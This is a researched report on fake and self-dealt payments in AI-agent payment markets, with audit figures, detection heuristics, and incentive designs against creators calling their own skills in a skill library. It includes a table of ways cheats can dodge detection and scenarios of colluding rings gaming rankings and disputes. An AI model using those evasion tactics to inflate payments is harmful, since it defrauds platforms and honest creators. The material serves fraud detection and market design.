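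The market looks much more concentrated when wallets are grouped by operator. It takes 112 wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators. The researchers didn't treat funding from the same exchange as enough reason to group wallets, since an exchange funds thousands of unrelated people.

Ling and colleagues then classified each payment as fictitious, internal or unattributed. A payment was fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if both wallets were in a group that no money ever left. It was internal if both wallets were in the same group but some money left that group. All other payments were unattributed. The last column is calculated from their figures.

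| Verdict | Share of payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | $23.9 million | $0.82 |
| Internal | 63.8% | $7.4 million | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | $12.8 million | $0.63 |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Four other groups passed $779,489 around without any of it leaving those groups.

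The amount that independent buyers spent is much less certain. It was $20.3 million if every payment not proved fictitious was genuine. The lower figure is $187,861, which counts only payments that demonstrably went to sellers in Coinbase's Bazaar catalogue from payers with no detected link to them. That is about 1.4% of the $13.3 million those sellers took in. Even the lower figure could include some self-dealing, because two wallets with no visible link may have the same owner.

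### Signs that honest agents also show

Investigators of fake trading usually look for behaviour that distinguishes a cheat from a human customer. Honest AI agents share much of that behaviour. They run day and night, repeat the same small payment and often get their money from a company account.

| Sign | Honest callers who show it | How a cheat can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls at regular intervals, day and night | Scheduled jobs | Add random delays |
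| The same amount every time | Anyone who calls a skill with a fixed price | Publish skills at several prices |
| Many calls from one or two payers | A specialised skill with one large customer | Open more accounts |
| Many accounts that start together | A company that switches on a fleet of agents | Stagger the start |
| Many accounts with one source of funds | Customers of a company that manages agents' wallets | Fund accounts through an exchange or separate cards |
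| Money that returns to the payers' funder | A company that charges its own departments | Leave the money where it is, or withdraw it through an exchange |

The timing of payments still provides some evidence. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with zero meaning constant activity. The median was 0.79 for payers who bought from catalogued services with no known operator, 0.12 for payers in internal groups and 0.08 for fictitious payers. The measure would correctly tell a randomly chosen catalogue buyer from a randomly chosen fictitious payer 85% of the time. But a company whose agents run a skill around the clock would look more like the fictitious payers.

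Accounts that appear for a day and vanish often draw investigators' suspicion, but they are less likely to be involved in self-dealing than accounts that stay active longer. Only about 2% of payers in the fictitious and internal groups were active on a single day, compared with 73% of all payers. Someone who has made the effort to set up many wallets keeps using them, while an honest newcomer may try a service once. A long history therefore doesn't prove that an account is genuine.

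Combining several signs in a statistical model doesn't solve the problem. Ling and colleagues asked seven people to label 500 payers as genuine or not, then trained models on the 438 with a clear verdict. The models used only behaviour, such as the number of payments and days of activity, and flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. But the labellers had judged payers on similar behaviour, so the models would have learned any bias they had against genuine automated payers. Ling and colleagues left the estimate out of their main results for that reason.

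The models' error rates would also be a serious problem for a library in which most callers are honest. The best model caught 84% of the payers that people had labelled fake, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the genuine ones. In a library with 10,000 callers, 500 of them fake, it would catch about 420 fakes but also flag about 1,800 honest callers, so about four out of five flagged callers would be honest.

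The reliable test for self-dealing is whether the money leaves the payer's control. Ordinary customers may get their money from one company account and pay at perfectly regular intervals, but a seller has no ordinary reason to send its income back to the account that funded its customers. Ling and colleagues based their verdicts on whether money flowed back this way and used timing only as supporting evidence.

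### A circuit of 337 wallets

The largest internal group surrounds a payment service called lnpay. This is the group from the earlier example, which made 31.6 million payments at a net cost of $6,917, or about $0.0002 each. A funder started with $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 at a time. Their payments totaled $415,765, so if the $10,000 was the only outside money, each dollar was spent about 42 times on average.

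The platform's cut and the running cost in the earlier condition for profitable self-use were both close to zero. A library taking a 15% cut of the same payments would have collected about $62,000. Processing these payments at Coinbase's present charge of $0.001 per transaction would cost about $31,600, unless the seller settled them in batches.

The group may still have served real customers. Ling and colleagues cite a product page that lists lnpay as the payment gateway of AIsa, a platform through which agents pay for data. They compare payments within such a group to a payment processor's internal bookkeeping. The payments may reflect real business, but they aren't 31.6 million purchases by independent customers.

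A similar case on Polygon, another blockchain, shows how little payments alone can reveal about self-dealing. The research company Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets appeared on 18 January 2026 and made 1.93 million payments by the end of the month, 92% of all the payments it counted. Almost every payment was for one cent and went to an AIsa address. The wallets made nearly equal numbers of payments, then cut back sharply together on 1 February.

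Four Pillars considers whether AIsa's agents were collecting data on a fixed schedule or someone was using bots to inflate the figures. The address remained active long after January. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an audit by a company that sells blockchain data, attributes 5.7 million one-cent payments to the address. AIsa's server logs could help settle the question by showing whether the requests were for different things. A library that hosts skills has that kind of evidence about its own callers.

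### The fee that began on 1 January

Coinbase, which handled 64% of the payments in the study, began charging a fee for each one on 1 January 2026. The number of payments on Base fell that day by about 684,000, roughly half of December's daily average. Ling and colleagues describe this as the largest sustained fall in the period. The wider market also shrank, by more than 92% across several blockchains between December and February, according to figures from the analytics company Artemis reported by BeInCrypto.

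A small fee should have this effect if most payments exist only to raise a count. A genuine buyer who pays ten cents for a service will hardly notice another tenth of a cent, but someone who sends a million payments to themselves will pay $1,000 in fees. If every facilitator had charged the new fee, December's 43 million payments on Base would have incurred about $43,000 in fees.

However, some of the large fleets of wallets were shutting down within days of the change. The operators may have stopped because of the fee or because they had finished what they were doing, and Ling and colleagues do not separate these explanations. The three self-paying wallets had stopped in November, while payments were still free, so operators also ended campaigns for other reasons. A library could test whether a new fee makes operators stop by charging it to only a random half of its creators at first.

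Growth in calls can also mislead. Between October and December, before the fee, the number of different payers on Base fell from 175,234 to 46,791, but total payments rose because the average number of payments per payer increased from 23 to 920.

### Why other audits give different totals

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, applied simpler screens to payments on three blockchains. It removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left about half of the original $52.7 million.

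Artemis's own filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money around in circles, according to Levine in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The card company Visa used Artemis's data for a total that excludes suspected wash trades and tests.

| Audit | What it covers | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
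| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402 from May 2025 to April 2026 | Not stated in its summary | $15.0 million |
| Levine | One 30-day period | $3 million | $1.6 million |

x402's own website reported $24 million for the same 30 days in which Levine found $3 million on the blockchain. Bitquery's total is larger still, at $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone, because it counts every payment with the authorisation mark on five blockchains. A single service that moves money between blockchains accounts for 88% of it.

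These audits also disagree about what counts as suspicious. Hodge's minimum of ten buyers would not remove a seller with 337 linked wallets, though Ling and colleagues would classify those payments as internal. But it would remove many honest beginners. Bitquery counted 80,642 sellers on Base in July 2026, and 98% of them received fewer than ten payments that month, so they had fewer than ten buyers.

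x402station (2026), a monitoring service, uses a looser test. One of its rules flags a service with at least 1,000 calls in 30 days from no more than two payers. Another flags any service that averages at least 20,000 calls per payer. Its July report flagged only 19 services, but these accounted for 13.4% of all reported calls. Having few payers isn't suspicious in itself, since 93% of the services with reported use had one or two. A seller with 337 wallets could make a million calls a month and average fewer than 3,000 per payer, well below the limit. The service acknowledges that it can't see which wallets are linked.

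Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that cheats can't work around them. Its filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the peak day, according to Four Pillars. In December it flagged about 48% of transactions but 81% of the total value, according to CryptoRank. Ling and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 21% of payments but 54% of the value classed as fictitious. A library that reports only the number of suspicious calls could understate how much money is involved.

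Artemis keeps its filter rules secret, which makes the results hard to check. Visa's total includes 109.6 million transactions that passed the filter by April. Ling and colleagues left only 20.5 million payments on Base unattributed by June, and counted another 49.5 million on Solana without sorting them. Together, these 70 million payments fall far short of Visa's number. Artemis probably accepts many payments that Ling and colleagues consider internal, but outsiders can't confirm this without the rules.

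Hodge also estimates that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened $25.6 million, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million, came from AI agents. Both tests behind this range require a payer's amounts to vary. The stricter one also requires activity over several months and either purchases from more than one seller or an entry in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss agents with a single purpose. A skill library needs to know whether the payer is independent of the seller, rather than whether the payer is an AI. An agent that calls one fixed-price skill every day would fail both tests, even though its owner might be an excellent customer.

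### What following the money misses

A careful cheat can hide the link between wallets by funding them through different exchange accounts. The three wallets that paid themselves had received their first money from two exchanges, so the grouping rules did not link them to anyone. Ling and colleagues caught them only because each wallet was both payer and recipient. If the owners had paid other wallets funded through different exchange accounts, those payments might have counted as unattributed, raising the unattributed share from 15% to about 35%.

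A cheat can also delay sending the money back to the paying wallet. Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that sent 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days. The recipient made only six payments in that time, so an auditor would find no return flow. The payer might be a real customer, or one person might own both wallets and not have collected the money yet.

The test also passes calls that creators make to their own skills and pay for with an employer's money or a stolen card, because that money does leave the payer.

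The test can also put useful calls in the internal category. For example, a company might publish a skill and have 20 departments call it from accounts funded by head office. Ling and colleagues allow for some uncertainty about their groups. When they accept only internal groups supported by at least two independent pieces of evidence, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85% to 72%.

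These shares can't be applied directly to skills. Levine reports that x402 buyers mostly pay for developer tools, such as web scraping at one cent per query, browser sessions and image generation. Public indexes also ranked x402 services by number of payments while facilitators covered the fees, which made faking payments both rewarding and nearly free. A skill library that neither ranks by number of payments nor has its fees covered should attract less self-dealing.

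### Checks on a library's own logs

A library knows much more than a blockchain does, including its callers' payment cards, the bank accounts that receive royalties and, for hosted skills, every request and result. It can run these checks in order:

1. Set aside calls from a creator's own account and organisation. Most will be tests. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026), a small analytics project's published rules, keeps self-testing separate from suspected fraud, because checking one's own service is normal.
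2. Link accounts that share a payment card, bank account or source of prepaid credit. Leave out any source that funds unrelated customers, such as an agency that runs agents for many clients.
3. Check whether royalties come back as fees, as they did in Michael Smith's streaming fraud.
4. Compare each creator's total calls with the calls from outside the creator's linked group.
5. Read a sample of requests and results. Repeated inputs, empty answers and results that the caller never opened are stronger evidence than regular timing.

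For the fourth check, Ling and colleagues provide a simple measure, which they call the inflation factor:

inflation factor = all payments by the group / payments that went outside the group.

The factor exceeded 7,800 in one group on Base. A library can adapt the measure to the calls a skill receives. If a skill has 50,000 paid calls in a month and 45,000 come from accounts that share the creator's bank account, only 5,000 come from outside, so the factor is 50,000 divided by 5,000, or 10. The library should investigate before it calls this fraud, but it can leave the 45,000 calls out of the skill's public count in the meantime.

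Finding the most suspicious group of creators is NP-hard, so checking every possible combination isn't practical. Starting from shared cards and bank accounts narrows the search to groups with a known financial link. Timing and equal call counts can then help decide which groups to examine first.

x402watch's rule for coordinated accounts shows both the use and the weakness of such signs. It flags a seller with at least ten buyers if the buyers make similar numbers of payments and either pay the same amount or start within the same half hour. In one case, 60 buyers met all these conditions. But buyers of a fixed-price skill always pay the same amount, so a company with 20 agents on the same schedule could trigger the rule. The project shows a suspicion publicly only when its confidence score is at least 0.7, and lets sellers publish an objection beside it.

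Customer ratings are poor evidence that calls are genuine. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings in the ERC-8004 agent registry on three blockchains. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can use another wallet. The median cost of a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055. Depending on the blockchain, 59–91% of reviewers showed signs of coordination, and removing their ratings left 16–87% of the rated agents with no ratings. A registry entry is also weak evidence, since only 3–15% of entries had a valid file that listed at least one service.

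A library also needs to estimate what its checks miss. Each quarter, it can pick 100 creators at random, flagged or not, and investigate them all thoroughly. If it finds no self-dealing, the true rate among creators is probably below 3%. But a few creators may collect most of the royalties, so the library should examine the highest earners separately.

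## Making self-dealing unprofitable

Creators who call their own skills can hide the links between their accounts from an audit, but they still have to pay for each call. A library can therefore try to set its rules so that these self-calls lose money even if nobody detects them. Most such rules also take something from honest creators. The evidence comes from proposed designs, simulations and agent payments in general.

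The creator in the earlier example makes a million self-calls at one cent each. With a 15% platform cut, a running cost of $0.001 per call and a match of $0.003 per call, they make a profit of $500. Each row of the table adds one rule to that scheme. The last column shows what the same rule would cost an honest creator with a million genuine calls a month, at 5% annual interest.

| Added rule | Self-dealer's result | Cost to an honest creator |
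|---|---|---|
| None | +$500 | $0 |
| Destroy 1% of each fee | +$400 | $100 |
| Destroy 20% of each fee | −$1,500 | $2,000 |
| Require a $6,000 deposit and catch one self-dealer in ten | −$125 | $25 in interest |
| Pay creators after 30 days | About +$455 | About $48 in interest |
| Match only each caller's first 1,000 calls, if an extra account costs $1 | −$500 | $0 if no caller exceeds the limit, $2,970 if ten companies make all the calls |

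### Burns, deposits and delays

A burn is a part of each fee that the payment system destroys, so neither the platform nor the creator can collect it. It raises the cost of self-dealing just as a larger platform cut would. But the platform earns nothing from a burn, so a burn gives it less reason to tolerate self-calls than a larger cut would.

A burn deters self-dealing only if the self-dealer loses more to it than they gain from outside rewards. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) shows this for people who earn a commission by referring buyers. In its example, the platform takes 1.5% of a $512.40 sale and gives the referrer 60% of that. A seller who refers a purchase from their own shop loses the other 40%, or $3.08. A launch bonus of $5 per sale would turn this loss into a profit of $1.92. On one-cent calls, the same rates would cost a self-dealer only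 $60 per million calls.

A refundable deposit costs its owner only the interest, unless the library has grounds to keep it. It deters self-dealing if

q × D > gain,

where D is the deposit and q is the chance that the library catches the self-dealer and takes it. With a gain of $500 and a one-in-ten chance, the deposit must exceed $5,000. If the library requires a deposit for each account, someone with 50 fake accounts must lock up 50 times as much. This stops people who can't raise the money, but anyone who avoids detection gets it all back.

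*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets without lasting identities, ties the deposit to the amount of business an agent handles, so an agent with more opportunity to cheat has more to lose. A deposit that scales this way also suits small creators better than a flat one. A flat $100 deposit would cost 42 cents a month in interest, more than twice what the average agent service outside the top three earns at list price.

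A payout delay costs self-dealers little, but it stops them from immediately spending the same money again. In the earlier ring, $100 covered about 40,000 calls because the fees came straight back. With a 30-day delay, it covers at most 10,000 calls a month, and making a million calls within a month would take $10,000 up front. The delay also gives the library time to run its checks before it pays out, but honest creators have to pay for models and servers while they wait. Mohammadkhani and colleagues would adjust the delay according to how well the platform knows the seller.

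### Acceptance, caps and identity checks

With escrow, a neutral party or a blockchain contract holds the caller's payment until the caller accepts the result. This protects callers from skills that fail, but a creator who is also the caller will accept their own result. An outside evaluator can help only if it is independent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that a provider can bribe an evaluator, register many evaluators to influence which one is selected, or secretly own the one that makes the decision.

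Evaluation is also expensive for small calls. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of ratings for agent services, gives $1 as an example of an evaluator's minimum, 100 times the median payment in its data.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues require different evidence for different kinds of purchase. If a blockchain can verify the outcome, the buyer doesn't need to approve it. For a shipped order, software connected to the seller's system signs a record, and the buyer has perhaps 24 hours to object. For freelance work, the buyer or an arbiter must approve the result. They stress that a signed record proves only that someone reported delivery. A skill library could likewise approve a file conversion automatically, but it would need a person to judge a contract review.

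A cap limits how much one caller can add to a creator's subsidy or ranking. Self-dealing is then profitable only if the profit per call times the cap exceeds the cost of another account. In the table, 1,000 calls bring in 50 cents and an account costs $1, so a cap of 1,000 calls makes self-dealing unprofitable. Dividing a subscription pool user by user also acts as a cap, since no account can bring in more than its own fee. Where callers pay for each call, the library can cap the match and leave the creator's fee income uncapped, because heavy users who pay for their own calls do no harm.

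The library has to count a call against the cap when the call starts, since agents can make many calls at once. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe a seller who has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit when 100 buyers each request a $1,000 quote. If the platform compares every request with the $90,000 total, the seller can end up at $190,000.

Caps also depend on how much it costs to open extra accounts. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of systems whose members pay one another in a private currency, concludes that a system can't prevent multiple identities unless it ties each one to something in the real world, such as a credit card. Otherwise it can only make extra identities more expensive. Even with such a requirement, ten people with their own cards can still form a ring. The requirement also reduces honest creators' privacy and excludes people without the necessary documents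 or cards.

### SYLVA's escrow and wrapper rules

*SYLVA* combines several of these rules in a market for hosted services. Its test case is a four-step job, the settlement of a cross-border invoice, with a different provider for each step:

1. The caller deposits money in a blockchain contract.
2. A router, the program that assigns the work, picks a provider for each step.
3. Each provider does its step and signs a receipt.
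4. The caller accepts or rejects the finished result.
5. If the caller accepts it, the contract destroys 1% of each fee and pays out the rest. If a registered wrapper did a step, 85% of the rest goes to the creator of the service it wraps.
6. If the caller rejects it, at least three other providers repeat the disputed step with the same input. If two-thirds or more of them agree on an answer that conflicts with the original, the first provider loses part of its deposit to the caller.

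On a test network, each provider deposited 2 units of the network's currency. A wrong step cost 0.5 units, 25 times the standard fee of 0.02. In one test, a wrapper charged 0.04 units. The contract destroyed 0.0004, sent 0.03366 to the original creator and left 0.00594 for the wrapper. A direct call would have earned the creator only 0.0198.

The router also steers work away from wrappers. It scores providers on past results minus a penalty for price, and adds a bonus for providers it knows little about. *SYLVA* proves that if a wrapper charges more than the original and does no better work, its score eventually stays lower by at least

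λ × (f_w − f_v),

where f_w is the wrapper's fee, f_v is the original's fee and λ is the weight on price. The bonus shrinks as results come in. Once it is smaller than this gap, the wrapper gets few calls beyond those that the router reserves for newcomers. With λ at 18, an accepted result scores 0.82 for an original that charges 0.010 and 0.748 for a wrapper that charges 0.014.

The proof doesn't cover a wrapper or copy that charges the same as the original or less. A hosted wrapper usually has to charge more because it pays for the original. But a copied text skill can be cheaper than the original, and then the price penalty helps the copy. The proof also assumes stable conditions. A router that discounts old results to keep up with changing rules will try the wrappers again from time to time.

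### A flood of wrappers and fake accounts

*SYLVA* tested these rules in a simulated market of 64 providers, with five runs of 1,600 jobs each. After 600 jobs, the simulation added 120 wrappers and 12 colluding Sybil accounts. Half of the wrappers registered their source and charged 0.014, while the other half hid it and charged 0.018. All the wrappers started with 4.9-star ratings.

| Measure after the flood | SYLVA | Ratings leaderboard |
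|---|---|---|
| Original creators' share of revenue | 86.2% (±8.4 points) | 0.006% |
| Genuine providers' share of work | 76.9% (±15.0 points) | 0.006% |
| Sybil ring's loss per 100 jobs | 2.513 units | 0 |

The leaderboard was a weak baseline because the wrappers started with near-perfect fake ratings. The test also used all of SYLVA's protections at once, so it doesn't show how much the burn, the royalty and the price penalty each contribute. Even with all the protections in place, nearly a quarter of the work went to providers that weren't genuine.

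The ring's loss depends on the simulation's high burn, which destroyed 0.002 units per self-call, or 20% of the standard fee. The deployed contract destroys only 1%. If the burn was the ring's only cost, the reported loss implies about 1,260 self-calls per 100 jobs. At 1%, those calls would cost about 0.13 units, roughly the income from 13 genuine calls.

*SYLVA* describes circular trades as strictly unprofitable, but that is true only if nothing outside the payment rewards them. Suppose self-calls attract real customers and running costs are negligible. With a 20% burn, a ring breaks even if every four self-calls bring one genuine call. With a 1% burn, it breaks even with one genuine call for every 99 self-calls.

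SYLVA's main defense against self-dealing is to remove the reward for it. Its router learns from whether callers accept results, not from star ratings or raw call counts. But a colluding ring can supply both the callers and the providers, and if its members accept one another's work, nobody starts a dispute. The router also arranges random checks at a rate of 5–10%, which can catch wrong answers, but the ring can pass these checks by answering easy requests correctly.

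This matters less if each caller runs its own router, because a ring can't change what that router learns from the caller's own jobs. But a new router can start from the public record of settlements, which would include the ring's calls. Acceptances in the simulation followed fixed rules, so the flood test doesn't show how much a ring could gain by approving its own work.

A ring might also abuse the dispute procedure. The contract checks that the providers who repeat a step have made deposits, but one owner could make several of those deposits. Unless someone else selects these providers, a caller who owns three of them could reject good work, have the three agree on a different answer and collect 0.5 units from an honest provider.

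Creators of wrappers have a strong incentive not to register them. On the test network, a registered wrapper kept 0.00594 of its 0.04 fee. A hidden one could buy the original result for 0.02 and keep 0.0196, more than three times as much. Hiding is more profitable than registering whenever a wrapper charges at least about 19% more than the original. *SYLVA* relies on the price penalty to limit hidden wrappers but acknowledges that this won't stop all hidden reselling. It suggests that creators give bulk discounts only to buyers who can show where their calls come from.

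### Rankings without raw call counts

Rankings can also combine use with quality. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which combines a usage score based on how often other agents call an agent with a competence score based on how well it performs:

rank ∝ usage^p × competence^(1 − p).

A higher p gives more weight to usage. Both scores work like Google's PageRank, so a call from a highly ranked agent counts for more.

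In a simulation of 36 rounds, a ring of 5–10 agents mostly called one another. These agents succeeded about half the time and were slightly slower and riskier than average. After the first five rounds, the rankings influenced which agents received calls. The table gives the range of final results across three types of task.

| Ranking | Ring's share of total rank | Average true competence of the top ten outside the ring |
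|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Observed success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the ring's share by about a quarter, but leaving usage out of the ranking reduced it further. If this experiment had 100 agents, like the others in the paper, an equal share for the ring would be 5–10%, so the ring still gained from its calls under AgentRank-UC. Krishnamachari and Rajesh argue that giving usage some weight can help when evidence of competence is noisy or incomplete.

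These results depend on measuring competence correctly. The ranking relies on callers to report how many calls succeeded. In the simulation, those reports followed each agent's true ability, even within the ring, but real ring members could report that every call succeeded. The paper's proof that a ring can't capture the entire ranking assumes that collusion doesn't change measured competence.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose countering false reports with signed reports, penalties and random audits of 1–5% of caller–agent pairs. Agents can also confirm how many calls they received, but ring members would confirm one another's false numbers. The audits would therefore have to catch most of the false reports.

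Ramji and colleagues rank services by payments alone, but count only payments linked to the buyer's own history. They used 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They start with the services a buyer already uses, find other buyers of those services, and look at where else those buyers spend money. A ring of colluding accounts therefore has to pay services it doesn't own before its payments to itself count. Its rating can't exceed the amount it paid to those services, however many accounts it opens.

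The researchers tested this on 813 buyers who later paid for a new service. They measured how often each ranking had put that service first, and the minimum cost of placing a fake service near the top of all 813 lists.

| Ranking | Put the buyer's next service first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by buyers who share a service | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
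| Number of buyers who share a service | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| The best overall of Anduin's three ratings | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

First place by raw usage costs so much because a ring would need to make 12.8 million payments to reach it. A place in the top ten is far cheaper and could still bring customers. Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting buyers who share a service, but manipulating it to take first place costs 23 times as much as manipulating that count. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so an attacker who expected to earn more than $8,259 from them could still profit. Reaching only the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

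The cost estimates assume that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses. A creator with one popular, legitimate skill could call it from their own accounts, get most of the money back, and then use those accounts to promote a second skill. The estimates also treat payments to other services as pure losses, but a company that needs those services anyway would build a useful history at no extra cost.

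### Deposits for skill auditors

A library that pays people to review skills or disputed payments has to guard against dishonest reviewers. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry, SIGIL, in which at least five auditors vote on whether each new skill is safe. The auditors look for harmful content, but a library could use similar payments for reviewers who investigate self-dealing.

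Each auditor makes a deposit and starts with a reputation of 100 out of 1,000, which determines the weight of the auditor's vote. An auditor who votes with the majority earns up to the base reward, in proportion to reputation, while one who votes against the majority loses twice the base reward. If a skill later proves harmful, the auditors who approved it lose money and reputation. The person who reported it gets 30% of the forfeited money, the auditors who opposed approval get 40% and the registry keeps the rest.

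If we ignore the registry's cut, an auditor with full reputation breaks even by voting with the majority two-thirds of the time. A new auditor earns a tenth as much but risks the same penalty, so must vote with the majority about 95% of the time to break even.

Shen and colleagues simulated 20 auditors, 15 of them honest, over 600 rounds. Auditors who always voted correctly went from 100 credits to 189, and those who were right 80% of the time reached 148. Those who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost all their credits, and those who cheated in half of their votes fell to 35. Every simulated auditor earned the full-reputation rate, so the results understate how hard it is for new auditors to start.

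Its proof that honesty pays best assumes that most voting power is honest and that no bribe exceeds the penalty. But a creator who expects a large income from a harmful skill might offer bribes larger than the penalty. If three of five auditors with equal reputations accept, they also hold most of the voting power. They can then approve the skill and collect rewards while the two honest auditors pay penalties, until someone proves the harm.

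Raising the penalty would not fix this, and it would hurt honest auditors who make mistakes. With a penalty of four times the base reward, an auditor who is right 80% of the time loses about 65 credits over 600 rounds.

### Newcomers and cheap identities

Deposits and reputations deter cheating only if an account has something to lose. If new accounts are free, a cheat can abandon one with a bad history and open another. A library therefore has to decide how much to give an account with no history.

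SYLVA sends 3–10% of its routing choices to providers with few previous calls, so that honest newcomers get a trial. Suppose a library reserves 5% of its 100,000 monthly calls for newcomers and picks among them at random. If there are ten honest newcomers and a cheat registers 990 names, the cheat gets about 4,950 of the 5,000 reserved calls and each honest newcomer gets about five.

AgentRank-UC gives every agent a minimum score. If this minimum is the same for all agents, someone who owns 90% of the accounts collects 90% of the total given out this way. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a higher minimum and increasing a new agent's influence gradually.

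*Manipulating Scrip Systems* describes the use of multiple identities as self-reinforcing. When providers are chosen at random, each extra identity brings its owner more work and leaves less for people with only one, which gives them a reason to create extra identities too.

To prevent this, a new account must cost more than the benefits it brings. In the example, five trial calls at one cent each earn 4.25 cents after a 15% cut, so a $1 registration fee would make fake accounts unprofitable. But an honest newcomer who earns 19 cents a month would need more than five months to recover the fee.

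Shen and colleagues measured the risk of trusting new auditors too early. With 40% of the auditors malicious, their simulated committee approved 0.84% of harmful skills when newcomers started with a tenth of the maximum reputation, and 7.89% when they started with four-tenths.

Waiting for a history also has a drawback, because many buyers don't return. Of the 136,646 buyers that Ramji and colleagues identified over 90 days, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days. Their method also gives a buyer no rating for a new service until someone who shares a service with that buyer has paid for the new one.

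A library can reduce the burden on honest newcomers by restricting only the rewards that make self-dealing profitable. It can withhold matching payments, free credits and ranking benefits until an account has a reliable history or a verified owner. Creators who call their own skills can't profit from a royalty that callers pay in full, so the library can pay newcomers that royalty from the first call to their skill, after a short delay to catch stolen cards.

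## Paying for measured contribution instead of calls

Rules against self-dealing can make fake calls unprofitable, but a library that pays per call still pays for genuine calls that help nobody. It could instead pay for a skill's marginal contribution,

Δ = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the share of tasks that agents complete successfully with the skill and p₀ is the share they complete without it. No skill library appears to pay this way yet, so the evidence comes from tests of skills and from research on markets for data.

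Suppose agents call a common skill 10,000 times a month, and it raises their success rate from 90% to 91%. They call a rare skill 500 times, and it raises the rate from 30% to 70%.

| | Common skill | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 500 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 percentage point | 40 percentage points |
| Extra successful tasks | 100 | 200 |
| Pay at one cent per call | $100 | $5 |
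| The same $105 divided by extra successes | $35 | $70 |

The number of calls still matters, because a skill that nobody uses helps nobody. A fuller measure also includes the value of a success, v, and the extra cost of each call in time and model use, k:

total contribution = n × (Δ × v − k),

where n is the number of calls. If a success is worth $1 and each call adds two cents of model costs, the common skill leaves its callers $100 worse off each month. The rare one leaves them $190 better off.

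### Whether skills help

Carefully chosen skills raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software, with each task run three times with skills and three times without. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations, and from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science.

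These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary published skill helps. The researchers selected the skills for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. The harmful skills tended to call for an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked.

Exam scheduling was one of the worst tasks in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A DeepSeek model solved it in all three attempts without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills favoured a mathematical optimisation method that the model struggled to carry out. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills, once by switching to a simpler method after the first one failed.

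Cheng and colleagues tested nine combinations and found that, on 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only three times per condition. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a skill, three runs with it and three without will still show different success rates 69% of the time.

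Cheng and colleagues also tested skills that a user might find in a public library. For 23 tasks that each needed one skill, they searched 37,596 published skills with at least 100 downloads and ranked the results by relevance.

| Model and agent program | No skill | Benchmark's own skill | Most relevant published skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
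| Qwen3.5-27B with OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

On average, the published skill added about five points, half as much as the benchmark's own. Other tests of existing skills also found modest effects. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) reports that SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public software skills on about 565 tasks. Cheng and colleagues describe the gains as limited, with some losses where a skill's advice conflicted with the project. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports a small average gain for every model over 607 tasks. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), results were worse with the skill in 87 of 947 cases, though some of those runs had crashed.

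Skills that agents write for themselves may be worse than none. In three combinations, *SkillsBench* had agents write their own skills before starting each task, and success rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some of the skills contained confidently stated mistakes, and writing them took effort away from the task. Any library that pays by the call risks paying for such skills, because automatically written skills are the cheapest to produce.

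The size of the gain also depends on who measures it. SkillsBench reports a gain of 19.7 points for GPT-5.5 with Codex on 87 tasks. Cheng and colleagues also used 87 tasks but found a gain of 11.9 points for the same pair. A creator paid in proportion to the gain would get 40% less under the second test. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so the two tests may not have used the same ones.

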